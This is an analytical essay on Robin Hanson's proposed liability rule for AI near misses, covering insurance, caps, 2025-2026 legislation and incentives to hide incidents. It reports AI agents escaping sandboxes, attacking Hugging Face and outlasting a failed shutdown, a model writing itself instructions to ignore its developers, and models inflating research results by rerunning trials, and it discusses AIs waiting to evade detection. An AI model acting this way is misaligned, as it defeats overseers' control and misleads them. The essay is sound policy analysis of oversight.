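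McCluskey gives 60 percent to outcomes in which the rule works as some kind of ban, which conflicts with Hanson's claim that it would be cheap if foom is not a real danger. The insurance requirement explains the difference. Insurers would base premiums on the risks they fear, and developers would pay those premiums even if no AI ever came close to foom.

McCluskey thinks an international agreement would be harder to reach for insurance than for a direct ban, because some countries would allow fly-by-night insurers that would not really pay claims. He also worries that China would see the rules as an attempt to exclude it from the AI revolution, which would increase the pressure on it to blockade Taiwan. He gives foom insurance a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, and calls this "a great deal" because he considers humanity's position precarious. Someone who shares Hanson's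 lower estimate of the risk would have much less reason to accept that deal.

### Whether anyone could provide the cover

In 2024 Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion, the bottom of McCluskey's range. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths. Under Hanson's multiplier, with M at $1 million and F at 2, an incident that met all eight conditions would exhaust the policy after about $38 million of harm.

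State law may also bar insurers from covering part of the award. Several American states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, on the theory that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. In the earlier example of $10 million of harm and three conditions, such a ban would leave $78 million of the $88 million award uninsured. A foom liability statute would have to make an exception, or the insurance would cover little more than the victims' compensation.

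Trout models AI liability on nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must insure themselves up to a limit, and the public in effect bears any loss above it. Trout would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe. Only the developer would be liable, which reduces litigation and the total risk that insurers carry. The developer's liability would be capped.

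Trout argues that without a cap on liability, insurance premiums would be prohibitive. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a cap well above that amount, backed by compulsory insurance, would still make it liable for more in practice than it is now. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects they would scale back their work instead.

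Trout also expects insurers to pool their money for risks this large, as they do for nuclear power. An insurer with no competitors can pay for inspections and safety research without benefiting rivals. The nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's two top executives fired by showing the board warnings the executives had not acted on. Nuclear power is therefore the best precedent for Hanson's insurance requirement, although McCluskey cites the regulation of nuclear power and small aircraft as a warning. Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation completely.

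Adding a cap to Hanson's formula would make the liability easier to insure but would weaken the incentive to prevent the closest near misses. Suppose an AI does $1 billion of harm, F is 2 and the cap is $20 billion. If the AI meets four of the eight conditions, damages are about $16 billion. A fifth condition adds only $4 billion more, and the remaining three add nothing. An owner whose AI met all eight would save nothing by preventing one of them, although Hanson wanted the incentive to be strongest in such cases.

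Weil argues that liability for AI should not be capped as it is for nuclear power. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, he says, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers and their insurers should bear the risk of catastrophe. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. However, an uninsured developer can't pay more than it has, so removing the cap would achieve little unless insurers expanded their coverage to match.

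### What insurers and legislators did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers already cover a lot of AI risk that they haven't priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of this cover is "silent", meaning that older policies for cyberattacks or professional errors might have to pay for losses involving AI because they don't exclude it.

Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI risks openly, while others are excluding those risks from their policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what insurers would pay. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against models losing accuracy as conditions change. Armilla launched a liability product with backing from the Lloyd's of London market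 in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, emerged that July. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, issued clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and the insurer W. R. Berkley filed its own exclusion.

None of this comes close to foom insurance. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. They argue that past claims are a poor guide to prices because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Insurers also fear that many claims will come at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Trout and colleagues expect that insuring against loss of control over an AI will require special arrangements, which could include a mutual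 insurer owned by the developers, government backing, or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

Legislators have been expanding the right to sue AI companies, mostly over chatbots that harm their users. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is still the only form of liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. He lists a 2025 California law that stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A Michigan bill would add punitive damages when such chatbots harm minors. The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers under product liability, which is partly strict but generally requires a defect.

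Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, also from 2025, came closer to Hanson's idea by proposing strict liability for some injuries that AI models cause to people who are not using them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI software sold from 9 December 2026 and lets victims claim for defects without proving negligence. None of these measures requires developers to carry insurance. California and New York instead regulate developers of the most capable models, requiring them to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

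## Whether the rule would make catastrophe less likely

Hanson's rule could never charge anyone for the catastrophe itself, because nobody would be left to sue. It could only make one less likely through its effect on smaller accidents. The argument in *Foom Liability* rests on four premises, which Hanson does not list separately:

1. Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so a dangerous AI will probably cause one first.
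2. Some near misses hurt people, and those cases reach court.
3. The precautions that prevent near misses also make the catastrophe less likely.
4. Developers take those precautions because they expect to pay if they don't.

If any one of these fails completely, the rule might still compensate victims, but it would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

### Whether near misses would come first

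A commenter on Hanson's post objected that people who fear foom don't expect near misses. They imagine an AI clever enough to manipulate its owners, and such an AI would also be clever enough to wait until it could win. If its abilities were growing very fast, its chance of success might soon rise from 50 percent to 99.99 percent, leaving hardly any time in which it might try and fail.

Hanson answered with a link to a Twitter reply by Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in foom. Yudkowsky wrote that if governments enforced the rule worldwide, he "could see it actually helping". But he did not say that near misses were likely, and worldwide enforcement is a lot to assume about a rule that no country has adopted.

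Hanson also repeats his answer to the complaint about taxing innovation, which is that the rule will cost the industry little if near misses are rare. That is true, but the rule will then deter little too. In the earlier example, all eight conditions contributed and the owner owed $2.816 billion. If a developer has a one in ten chance of such an accident each year, its expected loss is about $280 million a year, which gives it good reason to spend heavily on prevention. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is about $280,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one engineer. Policymakers could compensate by raising F, but only until the damages exceeded what the developer could pay.

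Weil's plan has the same weakness, which he acknowledged on AXRP. He thinks liability can work with few near misses if each dangerous system is likely to cause one before it causes a catastrophe. Developers who expect a near miss may take enough care that no case ever reaches court. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, since some victims won't sue and juries vary.

Weil also gives reasons why a dangerous AI might not wait. It might expect further training to change its goals, and so gamble on acting early. Or it might care only about a narrow task, like the AI in his clinical trial example, and not mind getting caught once the task is done. Even if one system would never reveal itself, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure which it has built. Weil accepts that if developers could be confident that some kind of catastrophe would come without warning,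 other policies would have to deal with it.

Events in 2026 support Hanson on this point, at least for current systems. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment walled off from the internet, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents of unauthorised activity. These agents did not wait until they were strong enough to avoid discovery. But OpenAI was testing them on particular tasks, and its account does not suggest that they were trying to take over the world. The reports are therefore consistent with the view that a later, more capable AI would wait until it was strong enough to avoid discovery.

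### From a near miss to a lawsuit

One LessWrong participant rejected Hanson's proposal, arguing that liability is for harms, not risks, and that extinction would leave nobody with standing to sue. The participant had not seen anyone describe a specific lesser harm that a court could act on. Another participant quoted Hanson's passage on near misses and gave the email phishing scam as an example. The first participant then asked for any other field in which people owe damages for a near miss that hurt nobody, and could think only of tobacco and environmental rules, where legislators impose fines outside the liability system.

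The sceptic took "near miss" to mean an event with no actual harm, while Hanson meant real harm that fell short of extinction and came about in a foom-like way. Once the defender had explained this and quoted Hanson's four-part test, the sceptic read the proposal as extra liability for harms that AI causes, and objected to it much less. Neither was sure how existing law would treat such harms. For incidents that hurt nobody, the sceptic had suggested that governments simply prohibit risky behaviour, and the defender agreed that this would be welcome if governments could do it.

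The Hugging Face attack shows that even an obvious victim may not sue. Hugging Face's chief executive instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and a full record of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did sue. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and relies on the state's new rule that defendants cannot blame an AI for acting autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

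Hanson's test requires that A hurt B, so a nonprofit that suffered no harm would have no obvious claim to the multiplied damages. His 2024 amendment could also encourage victims to settle out of court. Suppose an owner owes $88 million for $10 million of harm, and the victim would receive only about $10 million of it. If they settle privately for $30 million, the victim gets about three times as much as from a court judgment, and the owner pays about a third of what the formula requires. To prevent this, a statute could give the public its share of settlements as well, or let a public official bring the case.

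### Hiding incidents

Another commenter asked what a company would do if it caught its AI trying to escape and hack into military systems. The commenter argued that the rule "strongly encourages not telling anyone", because disclosure would invite enormous damages. Hanson replied that firms would want to prevent even undetected near misses, because doing so would also help prevent detected ones, which might bring heavy penalties.

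Hanson's reply works for precautions that a developer chooses beforehand, when it can't know which accidents outsiders will discover. If outsiders discover half of them, the developer still expects to pay half the damages. But it doesn't remove the incentive to hide an accident that has already happened. A developer can halve its expected damages by having half as many accidents or by halving the chance that anyone finds out, and secrecy may be cheaper. Because damages rise with each condition that an accident meets, a developer has the most reason to hide the accidents that other developers most need to know about.

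Commenters suggested paying people to reveal what companies hide. One preferred Hanson's older idea of fine-insured bounties, in which private bounty hunters earn money by proving offences and everyone carries insurance to pay the fines. Another thought an employee might bet against the company's shares and then leak the news. American law would probably treat that as insider trading, so a statutory reward would be safer. The damages could fund it. In the example above, an informant who received a tenth of the $78 million beyond the victim's loss would get $7.8 million.

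Developers now decide for themselves whether to report most incidents that hurt nobody, and they might well report less if they would owe multiplied damages for what they disclosed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six cases in September 2026, the earliest from the previous October. The company also set deadlines of six working days for reporting simple incidents and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complicated ones. Employees may flag suspected cases and appeal to senior leadership if overruled. Kai Chen, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called this a voluntary step in the absence of an industry standard.

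Outsiders can find some incidents without the developer's help. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the AI evaluator Transluce found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the finding. An AI that goes onto the internet may leave traces on other people's computers, but outsiders may see no trace of one that deceives its developers inside a laboratory.

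### Preventing accidents without reducing the danger

Hanson's rule is especially open to Weil's worry that developers would eliminate small failures and leave the large risk in place. To take an invented example, suppose an AI agent sometimes breaks into strangers' accounts to get more computing power. The developer can block its access to such accounts for $1 million, or spend $20 million finding out why it steals and retraining it. Either measure would prevent the thefts and save the same amount in damages under Hanson's formula, so the developer has a financial reason to choose the block. The AI would keep its tendency to steal, and might do so later in a way the block didn't cover.

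The developer might then be worse informed than if it had done nothing. The thefts were evidence that something was wrong with the AI, and there would be fewer of them for developers, insurers and regulators to study. In a forum discussion of Weil's plan, one participant wished for a policy that discouraged every bad outcome without discouraging small, early warnings. No liability rule can quite do that, because making people pay for small accidents gives them a reason to prevent them. Weil relies on his elasticity term to limit the problem, but Hanson's formula has no such term.

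Better monitoring and a reliable way to shut a system down would help prevent catastrophe as well as lawsuits, because foom requires owners who notice nothing or fail to act. Fried and Sabin report that, according to many security experts, basic cybersecurity controls could have prevented many of the incidents at OpenAI. But containment that holds one system may not hold a more capable one. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after the July attack, and on 20 September another model got out through a gap the company had missed.

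Weil argues in his LawAI commentary that holding developers liable in near-miss cases is the only way to make them bear the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. This is a good reason to prefer near-miss liability to ordinary liability, but it doesn't show how much safer the resulting precautions would make people.

### What developers would do about the cost

Weil gave AXRP an example of why developers might take too much risk. A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one in a million chance of destroying the world. By the earlier calculation, the expected loss of life is worth $80 billion, more than the expected profit of $50 billion. But the company can lose only what it owns, so the gamble is still attractive to its shareholders.

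Near-miss damages would narrow this gap but not close it. Suppose the company could pay $100 billion itself and had another $10 billion of insurance, and the system had a one in ten chance of causing a near miss that reached court. However large F was, the expected payment by the company and its insurer would be at most $11 billion. That would justify spending heavily on safety, but it is only about a seventh of the expected harm, and the gamble would still be profitable.

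A commenter on Hanson's post thought the damages would rarely fall within the useful range. Either someone would stop the AI before it hurt anyone and the owner would pay nothing, or, in the commenter's example, a bioweapon would kill half the population and the owner would be bankrupt anyway. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample because it hurt an outside company but did far too little damage to bankrupt OpenAI.

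The same commenter doubted that the rule could influence developers' beliefs, arguing that a developer would stop without any threat of damages if a near miss convinced it that its work was likely to kill everyone. On this view, the rule matters only when it charges for events that the developer does not regard as signs of catastrophe. The commenter overlooked developers like the one in Weil's example, who know that there is a small risk and accept it because most of the loss would fall on others. But the objection raises the question of how many such developers there are.

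Filan pressed Weil on this. Many people who worry about AI put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, and a developer who agreed with them would already have strong selfish reasons to stop. If they are right, most of the danger comes from developers who sincerely believe their systems are safe. These developers will give little weight to damages for accidents they don't expect. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer is more cautious than the developer, but not if everybody, including insurers, wrongly believes a system is safe. Weil said he didn't think any policy short of an outright ban could solve that problem.

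### The rule applied to the incidents of 2026

Three of OpenAI's incidents show how Hanson's rule would have worked in practice. In the sandbox escape of 20 September, an agent on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

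Fried and Sabin describe another case, in which an unreleased model kept summaries of its own work and added instructions in them to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. The third case is the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

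The counts below are rough. The last row assumes $10 million of harm because no court has quantified it. M is $1 million and F is 2.

| Incident | Conditions probably met | Conditions open to argument | Outsider hurt | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test reaches the internet | Agentic | Wide scope, negligent monitoring, fighting for self-control | None reported | $0 |
| Model writes itself directions to ignore developers | Agentic, intentional deception | Wide scope, fighting for self-control | None reported | $0 |
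| Agents attack Hugging Face | Agentic, stealing | Wide scope, negligent monitoring, fighting for self-control | Hugging Face | $44 million to $352 million |

Most of the award against OpenAI would depend on the conditions that are open to argument. Negligent monitoring alone would double the award, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit's lawyers allege the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards.

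Developers would owe nothing for the two incidents without a victim, although a model that tries to escape its developers' instructions is close to what Hanson fears. If the rule did not require a victim, OpenAI would owe between $2 million and $16 million for the September escape, depending on how many conditions a court accepted. The incident did set OpenAI back, because it paused training, but no liability rule caused the pause.

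### Whether the rule is cheap if foom is unlikely

A much more ordinary accident could cost millions. Suppose a household assistant reads in the family's email that they are going on holiday and turns off the heating on its own. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $5,000 of damage to the flat below. The assistant acted as an agent, and it caused the accident by combining two different tasks, so a court could reasonably find that two conditions contributed. The sum of the harm and M would then be multiplied by at least F squared. With F at 2 and M at $1 million, the owner would owe $4.02 million. A thousand such accidents would do $5 million of harm and cost the assistants' owners about $4 billion.

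Accidents like this would lead to lawsuits even if foom were impossible, because customers now pay partly for agency and a wide scope of tasks. The rule would impose a heavy and growing charge on these products. Policymakers who thought foom unlikely could set F close to one and M close to zero, but that would remove nearly all of the rule's deterrent effect along with its cost. Either way, the rule would not be the robust policy Hanson wanted.

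One repair would be to stop counting agency and wide scope, and to add M only when at least one of the other six conditions contributed. The owner of the household assistant would then owe $5,000, and OpenAI would still owe between $22 million and $88 million for the Hugging Face attack under the same assumptions as before. But developers would no longer save money by building narrow tools instead of general agents, which some people who fear foom would consider a serious loss.

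A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar proposal, that people who fear foom and people who don't agree now on events that would trigger tighter restrictions. They would choose events that only the first group expects, so each side would think it had made a good bargain. The arrival of AI agents would have looked like a reasonable trigger in 2023, when Hanson doubted that capable systems would become agents. Agents have since arrived, but the argument about foom is still not settled.

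Self-improvement looks like a better trigger, because AI systems are still fairly bad at it when they work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both knowingly inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores. Deception during attempted self-improvement would satisfy two of Hanson's conditions, but the people misled were the ones running the experiment, so no outsider could sue.

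Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If models come to routinely do some of the work of training their successors, lawyers could argue that every new product is self-improving, and the damages multiplier for ordinary accidents would start at F cubed. A statute could prevent this by counting only large and rapid gains that a system makes without human direction. That would restore some of what Hanson left out when he turned the foom scenario into a list of conditions, but courts would then have to measure how fast an AI had improved.
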